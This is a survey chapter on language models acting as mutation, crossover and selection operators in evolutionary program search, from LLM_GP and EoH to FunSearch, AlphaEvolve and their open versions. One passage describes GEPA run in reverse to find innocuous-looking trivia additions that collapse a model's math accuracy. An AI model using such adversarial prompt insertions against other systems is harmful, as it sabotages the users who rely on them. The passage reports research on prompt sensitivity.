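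It is also hard to control how much a language model changes a program. Classical geometric semantic mutation can guarantee that no output moves by more than a set amount. A designer can ask a language model for a "small change", but the effect on the program's behavior may not be small. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) measured this for programs that trade futures contracts. It defined the size of a mutation as the share of hours in which parent and child give different trading signals, and asked a model for low, medium or high changes. When only those words specified the size, the correlation between the requested and actual size was 0.02.

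They then trained the model on pairs of programs whose difference they had measured. They made the pairs by damaging good programs step by step with random edits, then reversing the order so that each step became an improvement. After this training, the correlation was 0.31. Preference training, on pairs in which one child came closer to the requested size, raised it to 0.82.

Better control made the search faster. Within the same 1,000 evaluations, programs improved faster with the final model than with hand-designed edits to program trees. On later market data not used in the search, the model's best programs had an average Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.45, against 0.35 for the tree edits. The model with much looser control averaged 0.48, so the extra precision didn't improve trading on new data.

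## Operators written as prompts

Training a model for the job, as Siper and colleagues did, takes data and computing time. Most systems instead tell an existing model in plain English what to do with the parent programs. Such an operator is easy to write and can be changed by editing a sentence, but the designer has to find wording that works.

### A prompt for every step

In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) extend this idea to every step of the GP loop. Their algorithm, LLM_GP, prompts the model to write the first programs, run and score them, select parents, carry out crossover and mutation, decide which programs survive, and pick the winner.

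For each of these operators, a small function fills in a template with the current programs, the system sends the result to the model, and a checking routine extracts the answer from the reply. The mutation template contains a few examples from the population, the request, the symbols the model may use, and the format of the reply. In one example, the request was to "rephrase" (x₀ × x₁) + (1 − 0) as a new expression, and the model returned (x₀ × x₁) + 1, a valid child that computes the same function as its parent. "Rephrase" is an odd word to choose for a mutation because it means to express the same thing differently.

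For crossover, the model receives two expressions and instructions to build new ones from their terms. Koza's crossover can only use code from the parents. LLM_GP's prompt includes the same restriction, but LLM_GP doesn't check whether the output follows it.

For selection, the model gets a list of programs with their scores and picks good ones. In a tournament, the designer can calculate each program's chance of becoming a parent, such as the 7 in 16 for x + 1 in the worked example, but nobody can calculate that chance for a selection prompt.

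A model can also return something unusable, so every operator needs a fallback:

| Step | What LLM_GP does with an unusable reply |
|---|---|
| Writing the first programs | asks again |
| Running a program | records an empty output |
| Scoring | assigns a default score |
| Selection | picks parents at random |
| Mutation | keeps the parent unchanged |

These fallbacks keep the search going, but they also hide failures. If many selection replies are unusable, the search is partly random, and a failed mutation looks like one that had no effect. Hemberg and colleagues therefore log every call.

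The algorithm was tested on a very easy task, finding x₀² + x₁² with 300 program evaluations. When GPT-3.5 Turbo handled every step except scoring, a run took about 28 minutes. When it only wrote the first programs and did crossover and mutation, a run took about 12 minutes and cost half as much. Classical GP took a tenth of a second. Selection produced the most errors, probably because a prompt that contains the whole population gets too long. Mutation produced very few, and writing the first programs produced none.

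This demonstration covers only one toy problem, but it supports the division of labour in most systems, where the model writes programs and ordinary code does everything else. None of the 13 earlier systems that Hemberg and colleagues reviewed used a model to evaluate code. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the model's role in this arrangement "low-level" because the surrounding algorithm controls the search.

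Later systems also handle bad replies more carefully. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), the system checks each new program's syntax, symbols and types. If a check fails, it sends the program and the reason back to the model, up to five times, and then tries a second model. No search in that study ran out of attempts.

### Five prompts for packing bins

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong et al., 2024) replaced the single mutation prompt with five that ask for different kinds of change. Its system, EoH, also stores a short description of the idea behind each program. The model writes this description before the code, and later prompts include both.

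One of their problems was bin packing, where the model again writes the scoring formula. Suppose a parent heuristic scores each bin as minus the gap that would remain after adding the item, so tighter fits score higher. It subtracts another 5 if the gap is 1 or 2, since few items would fit there, and adds 1 if the gap is zero. The table shows invented examples of the children each prompt might produce from this parent.

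| Prompt | Parents | Instruction | Possible child |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | five | Design a heuristic as different as possible from these | Choose the emptiest bin |
| E2 | five | Find their common idea, then build something new on it | Choose an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest bin |
| M1 | one | Modify it to perform better | Penalise any gap smaller than the item |
| M2 | one | Try different parameters | Subtract 8 instead of 5 |
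| M3 | one | Remove redundant parts | Drop the added 1, since an exact fit already has the highest score |

E1 and E2 are used for exploration and play roughly the role of crossover. The other three refine a single parent, and M3 is one of several ways to keep programs short by instructing the model.

Each prompt also contains a task description, the function's required inputs and outputs, and notes such as a ban on random numbers. With a population of 20, EoH uses each of the five prompts 20 times per generation and keeps the best 20 of the old and new heuristics combined. Parent selection favors good heuristics much less strongly. A heuristic's chance of being chosen is proportional to 1/(rank + 20), so the best one is only about 1.9 times as likely to become a parent as the worst.

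After 20 generations and 2,000 calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best formula was:

score = r / (eᵈ(eᵈ + 0.7)) + (s / r)·√d + c

Here s is the size of the item, r is the free room in the bin, and d is the gap r − s. The constant c is 0.8 if the gap is more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. For an item of size 20, the formula gives these scores:

| Free room | Gap left | Score | Rank under best fit (smallest gap wins) |
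|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 12.06 | 1 |
| 22 | 2 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 40 | 20 | 2.54 | 3 |
| 90 | 70 | 2.66 | 4 |

The formula chooses an exact fit if one exists. Otherwise, it reverses the order of best fit here and puts the item where plenty of room remains. This makes sense, because a gap of 2 will probably stay empty. The model's description mentions a weighted average, a "dynamic adjustment" and a decaying factor, but not avoiding near fits, so it isn't a reliable explanation of the code.

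On new problems of the kind used in the search, with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 100, EoH's formula used 0.80% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while best fit used 4.08% more. The formula from FunSearch, which made about a million model calls, also used 0.80% more. With 1,000 items and bins of capacity 500, the excess was 2.13% for EoH's formula, 6.75% for FunSearch's and 4.50% for best fit. With 10,000 items and bins of capacity 100, FunSearch's formula did better than EoH's, with an excess of 0.33% compared with 0.61%.

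Liu and colleagues also tested whether storing the ideas helps. They ran each version of the system three times:

| Parents in the prompt | What the model writes | Average excess bins | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.57% | 1.25–3.53% |
| Ideas | Idea, then code in a separate call | 2.13% | 1.00–3.72% |
| Ideas and code | Idea, then code in a separate call | 0.85% | 0.76–1.00% |
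| Ideas and code | Both together | 0.66% | 0.62–0.68% |

All three runs with both ideas and code in the prompts and in the replies beat every run of the other versions, though three runs is a small sample.

The evidence for having five prompts is weaker. With the total number of heuristics held equal, E1 alone was almost as good as all five on problems like those in the search, at 0.99% excess bins against 0.80%. But on bins of capacity 500, the formula from E1 alone had more than 50% excess bins, and adding E2 removed most of that excess. Liu and colleagues compared only one final formula per version, so some of the difference may be luck.

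### Which words the model uses

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, traced the code that six open models wrote back to individual tokens in the prompt. The parent's code and the short instruction to refine it or create something new generally had the most influence. The note with the parent's fitness score had the least influence in every model. A token of the parent's code had about 3 to 12 times as much influence as a token of that note.

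The method measures how strongly a token affects the output, not whether the effect is good, but it suggests that adding "this program scored 0.87" to a prompt may do very little. In all six models, the parent's written description also had less influence per token than its code, although EoH got better results using both.

### Reflections on why one program won

One way to make scores more useful is to turn them into advice. In Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReEvo*, one model writes programs and another, the reflector, comments on them. A generation has five steps:

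1. The system picks pairs of working programs at random, but never two with the same score.
2. For each pair, the reflector gets both programs and the information which one is better. It writes a hint about what made the difference. For two packing formulas, this could be "reward exact fits more strongly".
3. The other model writes a child from the two parents and the hint.
4. The reflector merges the new hints with those from earlier generations into a short summary.
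5. The other model uses the summary to write several new versions of the best program so far.

The hints from step 2 are short-term reflections, and the summary is the long-term reflection. Because the summary replaces the older hints, the prompt doesn't grow with every generation.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the hints make the search easier by letting the system take 40 steps from program to program, without selecting for quality, and measuring how similar the scores of consecutive programs were. The programs were formulas that guide a search for short routes through 50 cities. The correlation between one score and the next was about 0.03 without hints (a correlation length of 0.28) and about 0.46 with them (a correlation length of 1.28). In GP terms, the hints gave the search higher locality. The average route length also fell from 12.08 to 6.53. These averages come from only three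 walks per version, and the results without hints varied a lot.

The effect on a full search was smaller. The table shows the average length of routes through 100 cities, where shorter is better. For the last column, the prompts disguised the problem, for instance by calling the distances "edge attributes", to keep the model from recalling a known method.

| Version | Problem described | Problem hidden |
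|---|---|---|
| Full ReEvo | 8.40 | 8.96 |
| No short-term reflections | 8.46 | 9.05 |
| No long-term reflections | 8.61 | 9.32 |
| No crossover | 8.45 | 9.47 |
| No mutation | 8.83 | 9.34 |

Every part seems to help, but when the problem was hidden, results varied between runs by 0.7 to 1.4, more than the difference any part made. When the problem was described, removing mutation, the step that improves the best program, caused the largest loss.

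Ye and colleagues allowed only 100 program evaluations per search. They say that with many more evaluations the benefit of reflection could disappear, and that many open models at the time were too weak to benefit much. Reflection is therefore most attractive when each evaluation is slow. In their circuit design problem, a single evaluation took more than 20 minutes, while a model call cost about $0.0003. *MuEvo* (2026) extends the method to evolve several parts of a solver together.

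### Lessons from what went wrong

ReEvo's reflector knows which program did better, but not what happened when the programs ran. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the model that record too. GEPA mainly evolves the prompts of systems that are built from one or more language-model calls, though it can also improve code. It works like this:

1. The system picks a candidate and runs it on a few training tasks. It records the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each part, together with any feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
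2. It chooses one part of the candidate. A model gets that part's current prompt and the record, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
3. The system runs the new version on the same tasks. If the average score improves, the new version joins the pool, and the system scores it on a separate validation set.

One test system answers questions that require two searches. The prompt for the second search started as one sentence naming the inputs and the output. The evolved version is more than a page long and contains specific lessons. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the next query should be about the region.

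GEPA chooses parents by looking at each task separately. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only tasks 1 and 2. Selecting by average score would always pick A. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task, and then picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. It keeps B because B may contain a lesson that A lacks. Lexicase selection, which worked well for PushGP, uses a similar idea. In a comparison on four benchmarks, GEPA's rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate.

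Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, and MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser. These are the average scores on six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 54.9 |
| GEPA with crossover | 52.4 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system per benchmark, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38% against GEPA's 32%. Advice in a prompt may help less when the model lacks a skill than when it doesn't know what the task requires.

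This crossover does not use a language model. It takes two candidates that improved different parts of the system and combines the better version of each part. The evidence for it is mixed, as it is for crossover in classical GP. It raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B, where one benchmark score fell below that of the original prompts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drops to timing, since crossover can only help after the two candidates have improved in different ways.

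Agrawal and colleagues also tried GEPA on code for specialised chips, where the score was the share of the chip's vector hardware that the code used. GPT-4o with up to ten rounds of error messages averaged 4.3%. Adding passages retrieved from technical manuals raised this to 16.3%, and GEPA reached 30.5% without them. The same tasks were used to optimise and score GEPA, so the result shows how well it can search for a solution, not how well its lessons transfer to other tasks. Agrawal and colleagues call these results early.

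### Instructions that evolve

Two systems from 2023 had already evolved prompts. EvoPrompt, by Guo and colleagues, keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model to cross over and mutate them. One version borrows from differential evolution, a method for numerical problems that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. In EvoPrompt, the model works with differences in wording instead.

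In Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues, each task prompt comes with a mutation prompt that tells the model how to change it. For example, the task prompt might be "Solve this problem step by step" and the mutation prompt "Make this instruction more specific". The search also changes the mutation prompts. A good mutation prompt tends to produce good task prompts, so it survives along with them. Hemberg and colleagues describe this as self-adaptive. GEPA, EoH and ReEvo instead keep their instructions to the model fixed throughout a search.

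Classical GP had similar methods. Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf used markers that change where crossover cuts a program, and children inherit these markers in much the same way. Push programs can contain the code that produces their own children. In evolution strategies, a related method for numerical problems, each candidate carries its own step size, which also mutates.

A marker or a step size is a number with one fixed job, whereas a mutation prompt can request any change that the designer or the model can put into words. But a mutation prompt is harder to evaluate, because the search scores it on only a few children, and one lucky child can keep a useless prompt in use. All these methods, like models trained on their own successes, also risk spreading operators that change almost nothing, because such operators look safe.

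### Setting a mutation rate in words

In classical GP, the mutation rate is a number that directly sets how often nodes change. If each of a program's seven nodes has a 10% chance of changing, a child has 0.7 changes on average. A prompt-based operator has no such setting. Temperature doesn't set how large an edit is, so the remaining way to control edit size is through the wording of the prompt.

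A prompt's wording can have effects that are hard to predict from its meaning. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that make a model fail. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions for competition mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its replies with the answer placeholder itself instead of an answer.

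Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt can set the size of an edit. They used LLaMEA, a (1+1) search that evolves optimisation algorithms. Its standard mutation prompt was "Either refine or redesign to improve the algorithm", which doesn't specify a size. They replaced it with prompts that asked the model to change exactly 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the code, and measured how much had changed.

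They wrote five such prompts by hand, each stricter than the one before. The shortest gave only the percentage. The longest also gave the number of lines in the program, how many could change and how many had to stay the same. ChatGPT wrote six more prompts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo made large changes whatever size the prompt requested, and stricter wording didn't help. GPT-4o came much closer to the requested size, and its edits matched better as the prompts grew more explicit, especially for requests of 10% or less. The longest hand-written prompt was the best of the five. When the prompt gave no percentage, both models were more likely to make extreme changes.

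Yin and colleagues then varied the requested size of each change during the search. Theory on bit strings suggests that a search escapes dead ends more easily if most of its steps are small and a few are very large, so they drew each size from a heavy-tailed distribution. For a program of 100 lines, this distribution gives a one-line change about 43% of the time and a change of ten lines or more about 16% of the time.

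With GPT-4o and the best hand-written prompt, this search improved faster than the original LLaMEA. With the best prompt ChatGPT wrote, it was no better, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo it was slightly worse. Each version had only five runs, and the results for the original came from an earlier paper. Both models are old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions more closely.

*Optimizing Photonic Structures with Large Language Model Driven Algorithm Discovery* (2025) reused the longest prompt to design optical devices, but its published version contains a mistake in the formula for how many lines may change. The formula takes the smaller of 1 and the requested percentage of the program's lines, when it was presumably meant to guarantee at least one line. For a 100-line program and a request of 10%, one sentence of the prompt therefore allows ten lines to change and the next allows only one.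 In ordinary code, this mistake would cap every edit at one line and someone would probably notice, but a language model still produces some edit when given the contradictory instructions.

A firmer way to limit edits is to restrict the reply format. *SMCEvolve* (2026) uses two kinds of mutation prompt. One requires a list of passages to find and replace, and tells the model to make small, precise edits. The other requires a complete new program. Each has a version that includes only the parent program and a version that adds other good programs for inspiration. A model could still replace half the program using the first format, but it would have to copy out all the code it was replacing.

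All these methods control how much text changes, not how much the program's behaviour changes. The bare words "low", "medium" and "high" gave Siper and colleagues almost no control over behaviour. The words also made their search worse, with an average Sharpe ratio of −0.06 on new data, compared with 0.16 without them.

After training on measured differences, the same words led to different kinds of edit. For "low", 86% of the edits changed only a parameter. For "high", fewer than 1% did, and the model mostly replaced the program's market indicators or swapped its comparisons. This suggests that designers who can't train a model could ask for a kind of edit instead of a size. EoH's M2 prompt already does this by allowing changes only to parameters, though nobody seems to have measured how well it limits the change in behaviour.

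## Complete systems from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, put prompts like those in the previous section inside large distributed systems, where many copies of a language model write programs and many more processors test them.

### One function in FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch mainly on the cap set problem. It concerns lists of n numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their entries are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the goal is to find the largest one. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6.

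The user writes a skeleton, a program with one part left open. Here the skeleton goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that always returns 0. In Burke's 2006 bin-packing work, a person likewise wrote the loop and GP evolved the scoring formula.

If every priority is 0, the skeleton goes through the lists in the order they come. In counting order, it ends up with the 2ⁿ lists that contain only 0s and 1s. The table compares this with two invented priority functions, where x, y and z are the first three entries of a list.

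| Priority function | Size for n = 3 | Size for n = 4 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Minus the number of zeros in the list | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 if x² + y² and z leave the same remainder when divided by 3, otherwise 0 | 9 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Largest possible cap set | 9 | 20 | 14.5 |

To make a new program, FunSearch picks two earlier ones and writes them into a prompt in order of score, with version numbers. With two of the functions above, the prompt would end roughly like this:

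```
def priority_v0(v, n):
    return 0.0

def priority_v1(v, n):
    return (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3 == v[2]

def priority_v2(v, n):
    # Improve over priority_v1
```

The model continues the text by writing the body of version 2. The comment in the last line is a request for an improvement, and the numbering suggests that later versions are better. This is close to Meyerson's crossover, in which the model continues a list. Two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and each additional program helped less.

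The evaluator then runs the skeleton with the new function for each n the user chose. FunSearch throws away functions that crash, run out of time or memory, or produce an invalid answer, and stores the rest.

### The program database

FunSearch divides its stored programs into islands, which all start from the same initial program. For each prompt, it picks an island at random, takes the prompt's two programs from it, and stores the new program on the same island.

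Within an island, FunSearch groups programs by their scores on each input. The first two functions in the table both score (8, 16), so they share a cluster, and the third has its own. The system picks a cluster first and then a program inside it, which keeps a hundred variants of the same mediocre function from crowding out a single better one. Grouping by score compares the programs' behaviour only coarsely, since two functions can produce different cap sets of the same size.

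FunSearch picks a cluster with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. At T = 1, the cluster with a mean score of 13.5 is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to be picked as the one with a mean of 12. The size of the gap between scores affects the odds, whereas a tournament would use only their order. Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch favors shorter programs.

Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs on the worse half. Each emptied island restarts with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This is more drastic than classical migration because it ends a search that has got stuck and uses its computing time to start again from a better program.

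FunSearch's experiments typically ran 15 copies of Codey, a fast code-writing model that Google did not train further for these problems, and used 150 processors to test the programs. Each result took about a million samples from the model. PushGP tested up to 300,000 programs on an exercise like Fizz Buzz, so FunSearch did not succeed by trying fewer programs than GP.

### Larger cap sets and fuller bins

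In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had 496. Only four of 140 runs found it. In the lower dimensions, FunSearch matched the best known sizes.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. For large n its size is roughly Cⁿ, where C was already known to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756. The set of 512 doesn't directly improve the lower bound, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.18. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore evolved priority functions for a related object called an admissible set, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into very large ones.

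The first success raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning function and noticed that it treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three and that the set it built stayed the same when the coordinates in a group rotated. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made it small enough for higher dimensions, and reached 2.2202. This gain makes the guaranteed size about 10% larger at n = 100 and was the biggest improvement in 20 years. The people who spotted the symmetry probably deserve about half of the credit.

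Two years later Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, raised the bound again, to 2.2203. Their model writes a program with several options marked at certain places, and an ordinary search tries the combinations. Three places with three options each give 27 programs from one model call. They report needing up to a hundred times fewer calls than earlier methods. Their prompt also told the model that the score depends on how entries relate to their mirror images and neighbours in the list. The 512-element function from FunSearch had already used mirror positions, so some of the saving may come from this hint.

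For bin packing, FunSearch started from best fit. The figures are the share of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum:

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, the smallest standard set | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, the largest standard set | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items, Weibull-distributed sizes | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items, Weibull-distributed sizes | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

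FunSearch evolved the formula for the standard sets using only problems as small as those in OR1, but the formula's lead over best fit grew with problem size. Like the EoH formula in the previous section, FunSearch's rules place an item in a bin that it fills almost exactly, if there is one, and otherwise in a bin that will still have plenty of space.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that rewards gradual progress, and a program skeleton that isolates the part worth evolving. The need for gradual progress rules out most theorem proving, for example, because a proof is either right or wrong.

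### AlphaEvolve and whole files

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as a much extended FunSearch. These are the main differences, according to the company:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors or accelerators |
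| Programs sampled | millions | thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, scores, test results and background material |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The user supplies a complete program and puts comments around the parts that may change. A crude program is enough to start with. From then on, the system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent and several other good programs from its archive. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and whatever the user wants to add, such as equations or a research paper.
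2. A model replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage exactly and gives its replacement. For short programs it can rewrite everything. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, supplies most of the candidates, and the slower but stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies an occasional better one.
3. The evaluator tests the child in stages of increasing difficulty and drops it if it does badly at any stage. A separate model can grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity.
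4. The system stores promising children in the archive.

The archive borrows from island models and MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a later account by users of the system, mentions program length and code complexity as traits that the archive keeps varied. The instructions in the prompt can also evolve, in a separate database, much as in Promptbreeder.

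Scoring a program in several ways often improves the one score the user cares about. Google DeepMind guesses that this happens because programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples to work from.

### Matrices and data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Saving one more multiplication matters because the method also works on blocks of larger matrices, so the saving repeats at every level.

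AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by numerical optimisation, rather than evolving the methods directly. It started from a standard program of this kind. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The number of multiplications almost never drops, so on its own it would give the search almost no guidance. Recording the frequency helps because a program that reaches 49 multiplications more reliably than its parent has improved. The final program was 15 mutations away from the original, with changes to the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function. In total, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

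Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

Inside Google, an early version evolved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the same for memory. The evolved score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

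| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 processors, 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The last two terms penalize lopsided use of memory and processors. On the second machine, the job would take half the free memory but hardly any processors, and a machine with no memory left can't use its remaining processors. Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of the whole fleet's computing resources. The rule is a bin-packing formula with two kinds of space, memory and processors, and GP researchers had been evolving formulas of this sort for almost 20 years.

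AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix routine by 23%, which shortened the training of Gemini, its underlying model, by 1%. It simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, although another design tool had independently found the same simplification.

### Mathematics with AlphaEvolve

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems. It found the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several.

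Most of the evolved programs search for an object instead of building it directly. Each program starts from the best object found so far and runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. Its score is the quality of the best object it produces in that time. One slow, expensive model call can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that make big, rough improvements score well early on, and programs that make fine adjustments score better later. The drawback is that the final object comes from a chain of programs that perhaps no one understands.

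In a second mode, the program has to solve the problem for every size n, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. This is harder, but the result can be a general formula. For the finite field Kakeya problem in geometry, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think system proved that it works, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

On a simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a strong one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less, so it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weak one, perhaps because the weak model produced different ideas.

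Reports differ on how much human work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent significant effort over many months working with AlphaEvolve to discover hidden constraints and the scores that best guided the system. Both accounts can be true, because Georgiev and colleagues chose problems with a clear numerical score and had Google DeepMind's help, while a new user may not know at first what to measure.

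Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collect reports from early users. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of a training pipeline, and a logistics firm shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. These are testimonials published by the seller, so they don't show how often the system fails. One user says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s model of human mortality "with no prior knowledge of that literature", which is hard to believe because the system is built on Gemini, which was probably trained on that literature.

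### Open versions

AlphaEvolve's code is private. Within days of the announcement, Asankhaya Sharma released an open reimplementation, which *OpenEvolve* (2025) describes. It has the same main parts, and Sharma tested it on packing 26 circles into a square. The sum of the radii rose as follows:

| Stage | Method in the program | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| Start | rings of circles | 1.87 |
| Generation 10 | hexagonal arrangement | 2.18 |
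| Generation 100 | staggered grid | 2.32 |
| Final | a standard numerical optimiser from a Python library | 2.634 |

AlphaEvolve's result was 2.635. About 40% of the gain came in the last step, when the model replaced hand-placed circles with a call to an existing optimiser. This change was partly due to Sharma, who had revised the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques when progress stalled.

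*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) introduced three main changes meant to reduce the number of programs that such a search has to test.

The first concerns parents. A program's chance of selection rises with its score but falls with the number of children it already has. The weight is σ(λ(F − median)) / (1 + children), where F is the program's score, λ sets how much scores matter, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here is an example with λ = 10:

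| Score | Children so far | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 9 | 0.073 | 16.5% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 56.5% |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 27.0% |

The best program is now the least likely parent, because nine attempts have already gone into it.

ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid testing near copies. It converts each new program's text into a list of numbers and compares this with the lists for the other programs on the island. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The third change is to choose which model writes the next program based on how much each has improved on the parents it received. ShinkaEvolve uses the more successful models more often and gives extra weight to large improvements.

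ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing result after trying about 150 programs. That is impressive when other systems need thousands, but circle packing has become an easy test, since ThetaEvolve also beat AlphaEvolve's result with a small model.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared systems on nine problems. Its own system did better than both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six with the same budget, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five. New systems tend to do best in their own comparisons, so this is weak evidence for a ranking.

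Outsiders have used the open versions for research. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve at IBM to look for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect a quantum computer's data. Five searches took about 1,650 iterations, 140 hours and $400 in model costs, and produced 465 distinct codes.

The searches first converged on a family of codes that store a lot of data but can't correct a single error. The standard estimate of how many errors a code can handle did not reveal this after 1.5 million trials, but an exact calculation did in under a second. GenProg's searches had similarly exploited weak tests by deleting code, and using a language model as the operator did not prevent the problem here.

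### What came from genetic programming

Most parts of these systems have a precedent:

| Part | Precedent | What is different now |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed skeleton with one evolved function | Burke's bin-packing formulas, 2006 | the function is ordinary Python |
| Islands | parallel genetic algorithms, from the 1980s | FunSearch wipes the worse half |
| Clusters of programs with equal scores | lexicase selection, which also looks at each test separately | FunSearch chooses clusters by overall score |
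| Grid of varied programs | MAP-Elites, 2015 | systems combine it with islands |
| Tests in stages | GenProg's sample of tests before the full set | the user can add stages of any difficulty |
| Edits to an existing program | GenProg's patches | the edits can contain new code |
| Mutation and crossover | random changes to trees or lists | a language model reads the parents and writes the child |
| Information besides the score | the vocabulary or grammar | written explanations, papers and error messages |

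The last two rows are new to GP, though Lehman's and Meyerson's groups had already used language models as operators before FunSearch.

### Who gets the credit

The FunSearch paper says that combining language models with evolution "can be seen as an instance of genetic programming". It cites Koza and six publications by Burke and co-authors, and notes that one of Burke's later systems, which remembered earlier items, could beat best fit. It also thanks several colleagues for advice on evolutionary algorithms, including Chrisantha Fernando, who worked on Promptbreeder. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the inventors of MAP-Elites, reviewed the paper for *Nature*. The AlphaEvolve paper places itself in "a long tradition" of GP research, and Sharma mentions GP in one sentence.

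Some of the same people worked on both the earlier evolutionary methods and the systems that use language models. Before Joel Lehman used a language model to evolve walking robots, he and Kenneth Stanley had developed novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of high scores. ShinkaEvolve cites their work on novelty search. Una-May O'Reilly co-wrote the critique of the building block hypothesis in the 1990s and the paper on LLM_GP in 2024.

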